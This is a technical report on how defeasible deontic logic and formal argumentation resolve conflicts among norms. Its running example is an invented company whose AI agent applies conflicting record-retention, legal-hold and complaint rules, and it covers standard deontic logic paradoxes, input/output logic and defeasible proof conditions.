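# Defeasible logic and formal argumentation for resolving conflicts between norms

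## Conflicting company rules and the example used throughout

Defeasible logic and formal argumentation are methods for reasoning with rules that have exceptions and sometimes contradict one another. In defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion holds unless a contrary rule blocks or overrides it. In formal argumentation, rules are combined into arguments, some of which attack others, and a mathematical definition determines which arguments a reasoner can accept together. Law has long been one of the main areas for testing both methods, and researchers have also applied them to business compliance and groups of software agents. The methods are appealing because they give the rules and priorities behind each verdict.

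Companies face the lawyer's problem on a smaller scale. A department writes a retention rule, the board adopts a policy a year later, a support team adds a guideline, and nobody compares the three. An employee who notices a conflict can ask a manager. An AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software) may encounter the same conflict in thousands of records and act on each one, and someone may later have to establish whether it acted correctly.

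### Norms and the obligations that follow from them

A norm is a statement that something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, or that one thing counts as another. In *Law and Logic*, Prakken and Sartor (2015) give the example of a norm that prohibits smoking on school premises and a second, classifying norm that establishes what counts as school premises, without which nobody could apply the first.

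Logicians write O a for "a is obligatory", P a for "a is permitted" and F a for "a is forbidden". F a is the same as O not-a, since forbidding an act means requiring its omission. Traditionally, an act is defined as permissible exactly when its omission is not obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the traditional definitions back to Ockham and Leibniz.

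A norm differs from the obligations it generates. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) point out that traditional deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, represents only the obligations, not the norms behind them. They consider this an obvious limitation for systems whose norms are explicit. For example, "delete this record" is an obligation, but an auditor also needs to know which clause it came from.

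Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, define a norm as an agent's evaluative attitude towards a behaviour in a given context, because they want a machine to keep track of what people expect of it. For company policy, the written clause is a better starting point because two people can read it and disagree about the same text.

### The company and its six rules

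The example used throughout this report is an invented company whose AI agent manages customer records. Six rules affect whether the agent should delete a given record. A rule with a higher rank number has more authority. A legal hold is an order to preserve records that may be needed for a lawsuit or investigation.

| Label | Source | Rule in plain words | Formal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Retention Standard 4.1 (2023, department, rank 2) | Delete records 24 months after the account closes. | closed24 ⇒ O delete |
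| r2 | Legal Hold Policy 2.3 (2024, board, rank 3) | Do not delete records under legal hold. | hold ⇒ O not-delete |
| r3 | Legal Hold Policy 2.5 (2024, board, rank 3) | If anyone deletes a held record, report it to counsel within two working days. | – |
| r4 | Support Guideline 3.2 (2025, team, rank 1) | Staff and the agent may keep the records of an account closed for 24 months with an open complaint. | closed24, complaint ⇒ P not-delete |
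| r5 | Classification rule, no rank | A record in the hold register counts as held. | register ⇒ hold |
| r6 | Classification rule, no rank | A record with a release notice counts as not held. | release ⇒ not-hold |

Words such as "closed24" and "hold" are atoms, the basic yes-or-no statements that make up formal rules. A comma means "and". The arrow ⇒ marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion follows unless a contrary rule blocks or beats it. A duty like r3, which starts only when someone has violated another duty, needs its own notation.

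### Where the rules collide

On the common view, which Azevedo sets out in *Uninormative conflicts in the general theory of normative conflicts*, two norms conflict when the circumstances in which they apply overlap and their effects are incompatible. The legal theorist Alf Ross distinguished three degrees of overlap. If two norms apply in exactly the same circumstances, they conflict every time they apply. If the circumstances of one all fall within those of the other, the narrower norm never applies without a conflict, but the broader one often does. If the circumstances only partly overlap, each norm can apply for years without conflicting with the other.

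The six rules form fifteen pairs, and three of these conflict.

Most records of long-closed accounts are not under hold, and many held records belong to open accounts. When a record of a long-closed account is under hold, r1 requires the agent to delete it and r2 forbids deleting it. The agent cannot comply with both, and if it follows r1, it violates r2 and triggers the reporting duty in r3.

Every record that meets r4's condition also meets r1's, because r4 repeats r1's condition and adds an open complaint. The rules conflict because r1's duty to delete the record makes keeping it impermissible, while r4 permits keeping it. Prakken and Sartor observe that explicit permissions in law usually defeat or prevent obligations, so a drafter can best model them as exceptions.

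**r5 and r6** conflict when a record is in the hold register and also has a release notice, perhaps because someone forgot to update the register. The rules lead to opposite conclusions about whether the record is held, though neither imposes a duty. The conflict matters because r2 depends on whether the record is held.

As encoded here, r2 and r4 do not conflict, because r2 requires the agent to keep a record and r4 permits it to. Olson and colleagues also use a category "optional", meaning neither obligatory nor impermissible. If the support team meant that deletion was optional in this sense, r4 would also permit deletion, and it would conflict with r2 whenever a held record had an open complaint. The team's wording, "may keep", is compatible with both readings.

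The conflicts also interact, for example when a record has an account that closed 30 months ago, an open complaint, an entry in the hold register and a release notice. If r6 prevails over r5, the record is not held and r2 does not apply, but the agent still has to choose between r1 and r4. If r5 prevails, r1 conflicts with both r2 and r4, and deleting the record would trigger r3.

Terminology for such conflicts varies. Olson and colleagues sort conflicts by the behaviour the norms concern, so they would call r1 and r2 a direct conflict because both are about deletion and their contexts intersect. According to Azevedo, Ross compares the norms' conditions of application, so in his scheme r1 and r2 merely intersect.

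Some legal theorists hold that intersecting norms conflict only in concreto, meaning that the facts of a case create the inconsistency. In one of Azevedo's examples, a duty to stop at stop signs conflicts with a ban on stopping near government institutions only where a stop sign stands near such an institution. Azevedo rejects the distinction because anyone can combine the norms' conditions without waiting for a case. From r1 one can extract "if the account closed 24 months ago and the record is held, delete", and from r2 "if the record is held and the account closed 24 months ago, do not delete". These are inconsistent even before any such record exists, so a company can search for conflicts on the day it adopts a rule.

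Comparing rules in pairs does not find every conflict, because a single norm can generate duties that nobody can fulfil together. Azevedo mainly studies this kind of conflict, such as when a doctor must help two heart-attack patients at the same moment. r3 could create one if a faulty script deleted ten thousand held records and counsel's office could not take in that many reports in two working days.

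Conflicts of this kind are a normal result of rules changing over time because, as Olson and colleagues note, people add exceptions and change their minds. The paper lists three common remedies: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Recency and authority both favour r2 over r1. The remedies conflict for r1 and r4, because r4 is newer and more specific but r1 comes from a higher authority. Nothing in the rules as written decides between r5 and r6.

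### Why classical logic handles exceptions badly

A rule has an exception when the facts meet its stated conditions but its conclusion does not hold. Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, does not allow exceptions because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises Σ yields φ, then Σ together with any further premises Σ′ still yields φ. Monotonicity suits mathematics, where new discoveries do not undo a proved theorem.

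Suppose a programmer encodes r1 and r2 as strict classical conditionals. An account closed 24 months ago, so O delete follows. When counsel then places the record under hold, O not-delete also follows, and O delete remains. Standard deontic logic rules out conflicting obligations, ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p), so the encoding is now inconsistent. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, including that there is a duty to delete the entire database.

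One way to restore consistency is to write the exceptions into r1, so that it requires deletion if the account closed 24 months ago, the record is not held and there is no open complaint. But someone must then establish that a record is not held before r1 yields a conclusion, and for most records nobody has ever filed a statement saying so. Each new board policy or support team guideline also requires rewriting the department's rule, until it no longer resembles Retention Standard 4.1.

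Non-monotonic reasoning allows a reasoner to draw a conclusion from what is known so far and withdraw it if contrary information arrives. Prakken, in *Logical Models of Legal Argumentation*, gives an example from contract law. An offer and an acceptance create a binding contract unless the person accepting was insane. A lawyer may conclude that the contract is binding as long as there is no evidence of insanity, but must retract that conclusion if such evidence turns up.

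Prakken describes two ways of writing this down. The first adds an "unless" condition to the general rule. Here r1 would become "closed24, and no exception to r1 is provable ⇒ O delete", and a separate rule would say that a hold is an exception to r1. The second leaves r1 and r2 as they are and adds a priority, r2 > r1. The list of such priorities is called the superiority relation. With either technique, a record of a long-closed account is due for deletion until a hold appears, and r1 needs at most one standard clause added to its original wording.

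The "unless" technique assumes a statement is false when it cannot be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a travel agent who finds no direct flight in a database and tells the client that there is none. That inference depends on the database being complete. Prakken and Sartor warn that the technique is unsuitable where the law requires proof of a negative fact, such as that a benefit claimant is unmarried. Before anyone encodes r2, the company therefore has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether an empty search of the hold register is enough to treat a record as not held.

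Most logicians in the field who give up monotony still want two weaker guarantees, cautious monotony and cut. Together they mean that adding an established conclusion to the premises neither removes other conclusions nor creates new ones. If r5 leads the agent to conclude that a record is held, then writing "held" into the record's file should not change any other conclusion.

Some exceptions appear in no written rule. In Riggs v. Palmer, an American inheritance case, a grandson who had killed his grandfather met every condition for inheriting, but the court refused him on the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrongdoing. Prakken and Sartor consider such cases rare in practice, partly because statutes already contain broad exceptions such as self-defence. Company guidelines often lack such clauses, so anyone encoding the guidelines should probably expect more unwritten exceptions.

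### Where the methods come from

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, is the oldest ingredient. Medieval philosophers in Europe and the Islamic world compared obligation with necessity. Mally published a symbolic system in 1926, and von Wright's 1951 work made deontic logic a separate branch of symbolic logic. Much of the later literature deals with paradoxes in which plausible principles yield absurd duties.

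Non-monotonic logic began in the late 1970s with McCarthy, McDermott and Doyle, and Reiter, who wanted to make everyday reasoning as precise as classical logic had made mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1980 issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted to the new systems as the field's coming of age.

Research on AI and law brought the two together. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues expressed a statute as rules that a computer could execute. This was a feasibility study on one self-contained act, and a project on the much larger body of British welfare legislation followed. At the first international conference on AI and law, in Boston in 1987, Gordon argued that exceptions in legal drafting make legal reasoning non-monotonic. Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues (2012) report in *A history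 of AI and Law in 50 papers* that a panel there treated classical logic and non-monotonic rules as competitors, but that the field now sees them as complementary.

Lawyers also argue about which rule has priority, but early non-monotonic systems took priorities as given, so researchers in AI and law developed logics in which the priorities are themselves open to argument. In 1995 Dung published a general theory of how arguments attack and defend one another, and much later work builds on it. The field has since moved towards machine learning, a shift that Villata, Araszkiewicz and colleagues document for the decade after 2012 in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches again. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate an Australian telecommunications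 code into defeasible rules. In one part of that code, which has the same structure as r1 and r4, a supplier must not close a complaint but may do so if the consumer consents.

### Two questions about encoding

An agent's choice is checkable if someone else can derive the verdict again from the facts, the rules in force and the priorities, and compare it with what the agent did. Encoding the rules in defeasible logic or formal argumentation should make the step from facts to verdict checkable, but it helps less with checking the facts themselves. Prakken remarks that legal conflicts arise more often from different interpretations of norms than from competing norms. For example, if a customer has not replied for three months, someone has to judge whether the complaint is still open. If they judge this wrongly, the decision can be wrong even when the derivation from r4 is correct.

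Whether a company can realistically produce the encoding and keep it up to date depends as much on accuracy as on speed. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages a day. With an early version of their prompt, a language model turned the supplier's permission to close a complaint into an obligation to close it. The same error in r4 would oblige the agent to keep every record with an open complaint, and an auditor who checked the agent's decisions against the encoded rule would find nothing wrong.

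## Choosing how to represent obligations

So far O and P have been only labels in front of "delete" and "not-delete". The logic the company adopts determines what follows from them, and a policy engine (the software that applies encoded rules to facts) acts on those conclusions. If the logic is unsuitable, the engine can give an agent duties that no department wrote.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) defines obligation using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives. O a ("a is obligatory") is true if a holds in all of them, and P a ("a is permitted") is true if a holds in at least one. For a record under hold, O not-delete means that the record is not deleted in any ideal alternative.

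In the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Pigozzi and van der Torre build the system from ordinary propositional logic, two axioms and one extra rule. Here → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

- K: O(a → b) → (O a → O b).
- D: ¬(O a ∧ O ¬a), so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves a, then O a is also a theorem.

D holds because every world has at least one ideal alternative, and no world can contain both a and ¬a. K and necessitation together make obligation closed under logical consequence. If a entails b, then a → b is a theorem, so O(a → b) is also a theorem by necessitation, and O b follows from O a by K. Separate duties also combine, so O a and O b together yield O(a ∧ b).

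Closure is often useful. If the agent must delete a whole record, closure lets us infer that the agent must also delete the address in it. But closure also causes several of the best-known problems with SDL.

### Unwanted duties from closure

In Ross's paradox (1941), "mail the letter" entails "mail the letter or burn it", so O mail yields O(mail ∨ burn). Burning the letter would fulfil this derived duty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Similarly, an agent that must report a deletion under r3 acquires a duty to report it or wipe the log. Wiping the log still violates the original duty, but an engine that checks each duty separately would record the derived one as fulfilled. If the engine ranked actions by how many of these two duties they violate, it would rank wiping the log, which violates one, above doing nothing, which violates both.

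Permissions have a related problem. Staff who read "You may archive the record or export it" would normally conclude that they may do either, but in SDL, P archive does not follow from P(archive ∨ export). If we add a principle that allows this inference, everything becomes permissible as soon as one thing is. For example, P archive yields P(archive ∨ publish) by closure, and the new principle then yields P publish.

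Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer starts from two rules: you should not kill, but if you kill, you should kill gently. If someone kills, the second rule yields O(kill gently). Killing gently entails killing, so closure under entailment yields O(kill), which contradicts the first rule. A company could easily write a similar pair by adding to r2 a rule that anyone who deletes a held record must do so recoverably. If someone deleted such a record, the engine would derive a duty to delete a record that r2 protects.

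### Chisholm's four sentences

Logicians call a duty triggered by a violation, such as r3, a contrary-to-duty obligation. Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are hard to encode. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. These four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

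The company's version concerns a record under hold:

1. The agent ought not to delete the record.
2. If it does not delete the record, it ought not to send counsel a deletion report.
3. If it deletes the record, it ought to send counsel a report.
4. It deletes the record.

If d means "the agent deletes the record" and c means "the agent sends counsel a report", sentence 1 becomes O ¬d and sentence 4 becomes d. In each of sentences 2 and 3, the encoder can put O before the whole conditional or only before its consequent, so there are four possible encodings.

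| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬c) | d → O c | Inconsistent: 1 and 2 give O ¬c, while 3 and 4 give O c |
| O(¬d → ¬c) | O(d → c) | Redundant: 3 follows from 1 |
| ¬d → O ¬c | d → O c | Redundant: 2 follows from 4 |
| ¬d → O ¬c | O(d → c) | Redundant: 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 |

With the first encoding, the engine breaks down just when the agent has destroyed a record that a court may want.

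Writing sentence 3 as O(d → c) is more dangerous because it produces no visible error. A statement of the form "if the agent deletes, ..." is true in any world where the agent does not delete, so O ¬d entails O(d → c). O ¬d also entails O(d → ¬c), a duty to keep the deletion from counsel. SDL does not allow O c to be inferred from O(d → c) and d, so the engine never derives the duty to report.

The third encoding does produce O c, but O ¬d and O c combine into O(¬d ∧ c), a duty to leave the record alone and report having deleted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates this problem, known as the pragmatic oddity, with a duty to keep a promise and apologise for breaking it. Pigozzi and van der Torre show that declaring both conditionals necessary makes the four sentences consistent and independent, but the ideal worlds still contain the false report.

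Adding dates helps with r3, because the reporting duty starts only after the deletion. It does not help when the duties have no order in time, as in an example from Prakken and Sergot: there should be no dog, but if there is a dog, there should be a sign.

### Deontic explosion

D excludes conflicts that people do get into, such as promising one friend to attend a meeting and another friend to stay away. The obvious remedy is to drop D, but K and necessitation still cause trouble. Suppose r1 and r2 both apply to a record and no priority decides between them:

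1. r1 gives O delete and r2 gives O ¬delete.
2. The two combine into O(delete ∧ ¬delete).
3. A contradiction entails every statement, including "publish the customer list".
4. By closure, O publish.

Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this principle deontic explosion. A logic that tolerates conflicts must not validate it. If a policy engine's logic did, one unresolved conflict over a single record would make every action both obligatory and forbidden.

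Restricting closure and combination to statements that can be true is not enough either, as Giordani (2020) shows for reasons to act. Suppose there is a reason to delete a record and a reason to keep it. By closure, the first gives a reason to delete or publish the record. This combines with the reason to keep it, since it is possible to keep the record and publish it. The result is a reason to keep the record and either delete or publish it, which entails publishing it, so closure gives a reason to publish.

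Giving up combination altogether stops the explosion but also blocks some good arguments. In an example from Horty, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and ought not to fight. Smith should therefore perform alternative service, but this does not follow without combination. Goble has proposed keeping combination and giving up closure instead.

### Faults of the logic or of the translation

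Some logicians attribute part of this to the translation from English. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that the usual explanation of Ross's paradox is how people understand "or" in ordinary language. "You ought to mail or burn the letter" suggests a free choice, but the formula only states what holds in every ideal world. De Boer and Gabbay, in *Two dimensional standard deontic logic*, describe the contrary-to-duty paradoxes as difficulties in representing sets of English sentences. Their two-dimensional variant of SDL overcomes many of these difficulties, including the Chisholm, Ross and Forrester cases, and they say it could have been presented in the 1970s.

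This diagnosis is convincing for Ross's paradox, since an engine can derive O(report ∨ wipe) harmlessly if it never treats derived disjunctions as instructions. The diagnosis is less convincing for explosion, because O delete and O ¬delete are faithful translations of r1 and r2. Chisholm's case falls in between. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether the intuition that the four sentences are consistent is mistaken, but finds no independent reason to distrust it. The remaining options are to improve the translation or change the logic, and most repairs do both.

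### Conditional obligations

Dyadic deontic logic makes the condition part of the obligation. O(b | a) means that b ought to be the case given a, and it is true when b holds in the best worlds where a holds. This semantics ranks worlds instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal ones. For the held record, the best world is one where the agent keeps it and sends no report, followed by keeping it but sending a mistaken report, then deleting and reporting, and finally deleting without reporting. With this ranking, O ¬d, O(¬c | ¬d) and O(c | d) are all true, and none follows from the others. Forrester's case also no longer produces an unconditional duty to kill, since closure yields only a duty to kill given that one kills.

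A drawback of dyadic obligations is that the agent may not be able to derive what to do now. Factual detachment derives O c from O(c | d) and the fact d. Deontic detachment derives O ¬c from O(¬c | ¬d) and O ¬d. Allowing both brings back the conflict between O c and O ¬c, so a dyadic logic has to restrict at least one.

Carmo and Jones use two operators, one for ideal and one for actual obligations. In the promise example, you ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but once you have settled on breaking it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem ambiguous in this way and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. A policy engine could use the actual obligations to instruct the agent and record the ideal ones in the violation log.

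Richer operators are also harder to write correctly. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) tested how well two language models, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, could translate 103 reasoning problems, many from bioethics, for a theorem prover. Each model used four logics (first-order logic, SDL, a dyadic logic, and Carmo and Jones's logic), with up to three rounds of correction. GPT-4o with SDL did best, producing explanations the prover could verify in 77.67% of cases. The dyadic logics led to more syntax errors. Both models are old, so the error rates may no longer hold. SDL's lead should also be interpreted cautiously, because a verified proof does not show that the translation was faithful, and SDL validates inferences that a company would not want.

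### When a duty carries over to more specific circumstances

r1 should apply when the customer lives in France, although it does not mention France, and it should stop applying when the record is under hold. If O(b | a) always yielded O(b | a ∧ c), r1 would apply to held records too. If it never did, r1 would apply to almost nothing, because real cases always contain further details.

Parent takes up this problem in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026), using an example of Horty's. You ought not to eat with your fingers, and you ought to put your napkin on your lap. If someone serves you asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers. In that case, the ban on fingers should lapse and the napkin rule should remain.

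The usual ranking of worlds also gives an absurd result here. In all the best worlds, nobody eats with their fingers, but in the best worlds where asparagus is served, people do. So no world with asparagus is among the best overall, which implies that you ought not to be served asparagus. The same reasoning, applied to r1 and an exception for held records of long-closed accounts, would forbid placing those accounts' records under hold. An engine would list every such hold as a violation by the lawyers. An earlier system by Delgrande avoids this, but it loses the general ban on eating with fingers even when nobody serves asparagus, so a compliance check has no such rule to test against.

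Parent's solution ranks worlds by how normal they are and, separately, by how good they are. To evaluate O(b | a), it compares only the most normal worlds where a and b hold with the most normal worlds where a holds and b does not. O(b | a) is true if the first group contains a world that no world in the second group equals or betters. A world does not count as violating a general duty if a more specific duty overrides it. For the asparagus rules, this gives the right answer about fingers and napkins without implying a duty to avoid asparagus.

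In this system, one duty overrides another only if their conclusions conflict, the first has a strictly more specific condition, and the first is not a response to a violation of the second. The last requirement prevents "kill gently" from overriding "do not kill". These conditions do not fit the company's rules well, because the case for preferring r2 to r1 rests on authority and recency rather than specificity, and r4 is a permission. Parent leaves priorities, and permissions that act as exceptions, for later work.

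### Norms as inputs and outputs

Makinson and van der Torre's input/output logic takes a different route and does not treat norms as statements that can be true or false. This answers a worry known as Jørgensen's dilemma, that logic is about truth while commands are neither true nor false. A norm is a pair (a, x), read "given a, x ought to be the case". In the simplest version:

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

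G is the set of norms, A is the set of facts, and Cn means "all the logical consequences of". The engine first computes the consequences of the facts. It then collects x from every norm whose condition is among those consequences, and adds all the consequences of what it collected.

Stronger versions of input/output logic allow reasoning by cases or reuse outputs as conditions for further norms. Reuse suits rules for formatting a manuscript, where a rule about the main font size can trigger one about the references. In an example from Makinson, John owes Peter $1,000, and Peter must write a receipt if John pays. Reuse would require Peter to write the receipt merely because John ought to pay, which seems wrong.

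When the output conflicts with the facts or with itself, the engine finds the largest sets of norms that cause no conflict and keeps only the output that all of these sets produce. In the deleted record example, it sets aside the ban on deletion, since the agent can no longer comply, and outputs the duty to report. If r1 and r2 both apply, there are two largest sets, one with each rule, so the engine outputs neither a duty to delete nor a duty to keep. The engine can use priorities to select one set, although Pigozzi and van der Torre note that not all proposals for doing this have worked.

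This approach does not remove Ross's derived duties, because the output still includes logical consequences. It also hides violations, since the broken duty no longer appears in the output. Norms can drop out for different reasons. In another example from Prakken and Sergot, a cottage should have no fence, but if it has one, the fence should be white, and a cottage near a cliff should have a fence. A fence on flat ground violates the first rule, while a fence by the cliff falls under an exception. An auditor would need the engine to record which of these happened.

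### Rules without closure

Rule-based defeasible deontic logic derives a duty only if some rule has that duty as its conclusion. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), one rule can impose a duty to pay on a customer who places an order, and another can exempt a customer to whom the vendor owes the same amount. Conflicting rules block each other unless a priority decides between them. Ross's derived duty to "report or wipe the log" does not arise, because no rule has it as its conclusion. An unresolved conflict also does not affect unrelated actions. Computation time grows linearly with the size of the rule set. Parent's semantics is harder to compute, since even a version without the normality ranking is already in the complexity class Π₂ᵖ.

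Without closure, an engine can miss what a rule plainly covers. Goble's example is a law against camping on public streets at any time. Someone who camped on a Thursday night could hardly defend themselves by saying the law doesn't mention Thursdays. Broome replies that the camper has broken the law as written, so no separate law about Thursdays is needed. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (2019), support Broome. If a second norm permits camping on Tuesdays, strict closure would still produce a ban for Tuesdays. They propose making closure a defeasible rule that a more specific norm can defeat.

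An engine can miss conflicts for the same reason. Suppose campers must not light fires and park rangers must light fires with a gas burner. A ranger who is camping has conflicting duties, but the engine detects the conflict only if someone has encoded that lighting a fire with a gas burner counts as lighting a fire. Similarly, if one rule forbids a company from sharing customer data and another requires it to send invoices to an outside accountant, someone must encode that sending the invoices shares customer data.

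Some indirect conflicts should leave both duties in force. Governatori and Mullins cite a case in which a shipping company planned to perform two contracts with two ships, then lost one of the ships and could perform only one contract. The court ordered it to pay damages on the contract it abandoned. If the conflict had cancelled that duty, the company would have owed no damages.

### Two kinds of permission

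Many logicians now distinguish weak permission from strong permission. Weak permission is permission in the traditional sense, the absence of a contrary duty, while strong permission comes from an explicit rule. The agent has weak permission to rename a file if no rule forbids it. Rule r4 gives the agent strong permission to keep a record with an open complaint.

The difference affects later rules as well as present ones. Bulygin observed that once a higher authority permits something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it. A board policy permitting staff to keep records would therefore prevent departments from forbidding it, whereas the absence of a board policy would not.

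Weak permission can also produce wrong results when an engine evaluates plans in advance. Suppose r2 is the only norm and no record is under hold yet. In the simplest input/output logic, nothing forbids the combined plan "place the record under hold and delete it", so it is weakly permitted. Pigozzi and van der Torre make the same point with the example of being employed and not paying tax.

Governatori and colleagues warn against encoding an explicit permission as an obligation that overrides a prohibition. Under this encoding, a sign permitting U-turns at a traffic light would oblige drivers to make one. They instead use either a permissive rule or a defeater, which blocks a contrary conclusion without establishing an obligation. Either would let r4 block r1's duty to delete without creating a duty to keep.

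It is less clear what permissions follow when two obligations conflict and neither takes priority. This matters when another rule depends on the answer, such as "if deletion is permissible, notify the customer". Governatori and Mullins consider three options: both actions are permissible, neither is, or the question has no answer. They choose the first because a duty to do something implies permission to do it, so each norm can act as an exception to the other. They reject the second because it would make every action illegal in a system they assume to be consistent. They reject the third because a judge has to decide whether the dependent rule applies.

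The argument against leaving the question open is weaker for an AI agent, which can stop and ask someone. If the company had set no priority between r1 and r2, deleting a held record would be permissible under Governatori and Mullins's answer. An engine that allows every permissible action would then need to check separately for unresolved conflicts before the agent did something irreversible.

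## Reaching a verdict with defeasible logic

In defeasible logic, every duty must be the conclusion of some rule, so the main task is deciding what happens when another rule has the opposite conclusion. Nute introduced the logic in the 1980s, and most later work builds on the version in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* (2001), by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues. Unlike most non-monotonic logics, defeasible logic was meant from the start to be easy to run on a computer.

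### The parts of a theory

A defeasible theory is a triple (F, R, >). F is a set of facts, which are statements that nobody disputes in the case at hand. R is a set of rules, and > is the superiority relation. The rules come in three kinds:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. If its conditions are indisputable, so is its conclusion, as in "emus are birds".
- A defeasible rule (⇒) allows exceptions, as r1 does. The standard example is "birds fly".
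- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but never establish one. That an animal is heavy is a reason to doubt that it flies, but it does not show that the animal cannot fly.

The superiority relation must not contain cycles, and it matters only between rules with opposite conclusions. If someone at the company wrote r2 > r4 to record that legal holds are more important than support guidelines, the entry would have no effect, because both rules favour keeping the record.

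Strict rules do not automatically beat defeasible ones, as Antoniou and colleagues point out. Suppose the company encoded r2 as a strict rule so that it would always win. If the engine's only basis for concluding that a record is held is r5, which is defeasible, r2 works like any other defeasible rule, and r1 can block it. *Deontic Meta-Rules* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) leaves out strict rules because a defeasible rule that beats all its opponents behaves like a strict one. The entry r2 > r1 is therefore a safer way to make r2 prevail over r1.

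### When a conclusion follows

A proof is a numbered list of statements, each with a tag. The tag +Δq means that facts and strict rules alone prove q, and −Δq means that the engine has shown they cannot. The tag +∂q means that q is defeasibly provable, and −∂q means that the engine has shown it is not. The notation ~q means the opposite of q.

A rule is applicable once the proof contains +∂ for every one of its conditions. The engine discards a rule once the proof contains −∂ for at least one of them. It may then add +∂q if it already has +Δq, or if all of the following hold:

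1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q is applicable.
2. The proof contains −Δ~q, so the opposite is not strictly provable.
3. For every rule s for ~q, either the engine has discarded s, or some applicable rule t for q beats it (t > s).

In symbols, A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r, R[q] is the set of all rules for q, and R_sd[q] contains only the strict and defeasible ones:

1. ∃r ∈ R_sd[q] ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a
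2. −Δ~q
3. ∀s ∈ R[~q]: either ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a, or ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] such that t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a

The third condition ranges over all rules for ~q, including defeaters, which is how a defeater blocks a conclusion.

The rule t that beats an attacker need not be the rule that supports q in the first condition, a feature called team defeat. In the standard example, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, two reasons to call it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, two reasons not to. The monotreme rule beats the egg rule, and the fur rule beats the bill rule. Neither winning rule beats both opposing rules alone, but together they do, so it follows that a platypus is a mammal.

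Published versions differ on which rules can beat an attacker. Antoniou and colleagues require t to be a strict or defeasible rule, whereas Olivieri and colleagues also allow a defeater, provided that some applicable defeasible rule supports q. The same encoded rules can therefore produce different verdicts in two engines, so an auditor needs to know which version an engine implements.

### When a conclusion provably fails

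The engine needs a separate proof to establish −∂q. It must have −Δq and at least one of the following:

- It has discarded every strict and defeasible rule for q.
- It has +Δ~q.
- Some rule s for ~q is applicable, and the engine has discarded every strict or defeasible rule for q that would beat s.

This is the +∂ condition negated piece by piece. As a result, no theory yields both +∂q and −∂q.

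A theory can, however, yield neither. Suppose the company adds one rule that classifies a copy as held if the original is held, and another that classifies the original as held if the copy is. Neither record is in the hold register. A person would see that nothing makes them held, but the engine cannot discard either rule until it has discarded the other. "Hold" therefore gets no tag, so r2 is neither applicable nor discarded, and the engine reaches no conclusion about deletion for a long-closed account. Software that calls the engine should treat a missing tag as an error, because reading it as "no duty" would hide the loop.

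### Rules that define and rules that prescribe

Defeasible deontic logic gives each rule a mode. Constitutive rules, with mode C, define terms or classify things, as r5 and r6 do. Rules with mode O impose obligations, and rules with mode P grant explicit permissions. In this notation, r1 becomes closed24 ⇒_O delete, which means the same as closed24 ⇒ O delete. Prohibitions also use mode O, because F a is O ¬a.

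In Olivieri and colleagues' version, facts may only describe the case, so every duty in the output comes from a rule. Rules may also have duties and permissions as conditions. For example, a rule that begins "if deletion is not obligatory" becomes applicable when the engine has proved −∂_O delete.

| Combination | Conflict? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| O a and O ¬a | Yes | Nobody can fulfil both |
| O a and P ¬a | Yes | The permission is an exception to the duty |
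| P a and P ¬a | No | Together they leave the choice open |
| O a and P a | No | A duty implies the matching permission |
| O ¬a and the fact a | No | The fact is a violation of the duty |

The Australian Copyright Act contains a conflict of the second kind. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) encodes one rule that forbids anyone but the copyright owner from reproducing a literary work, and another that permits fair dealing for research. If neither rule has priority, the logic does not determine whether a researcher may copy the work. Once the encoder ranks the fair-dealing rule higher, the permission follows.

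Governatori and colleagues prove that a theory never yields both O a and O ¬a, as long as the facts are consistent and the priorities contain no cycle. If it yielded both, every applicable rule for a would lose to an applicable rule for ¬a, and vice versa. With finitely many rules, this can happen only if the priorities contain a cycle.

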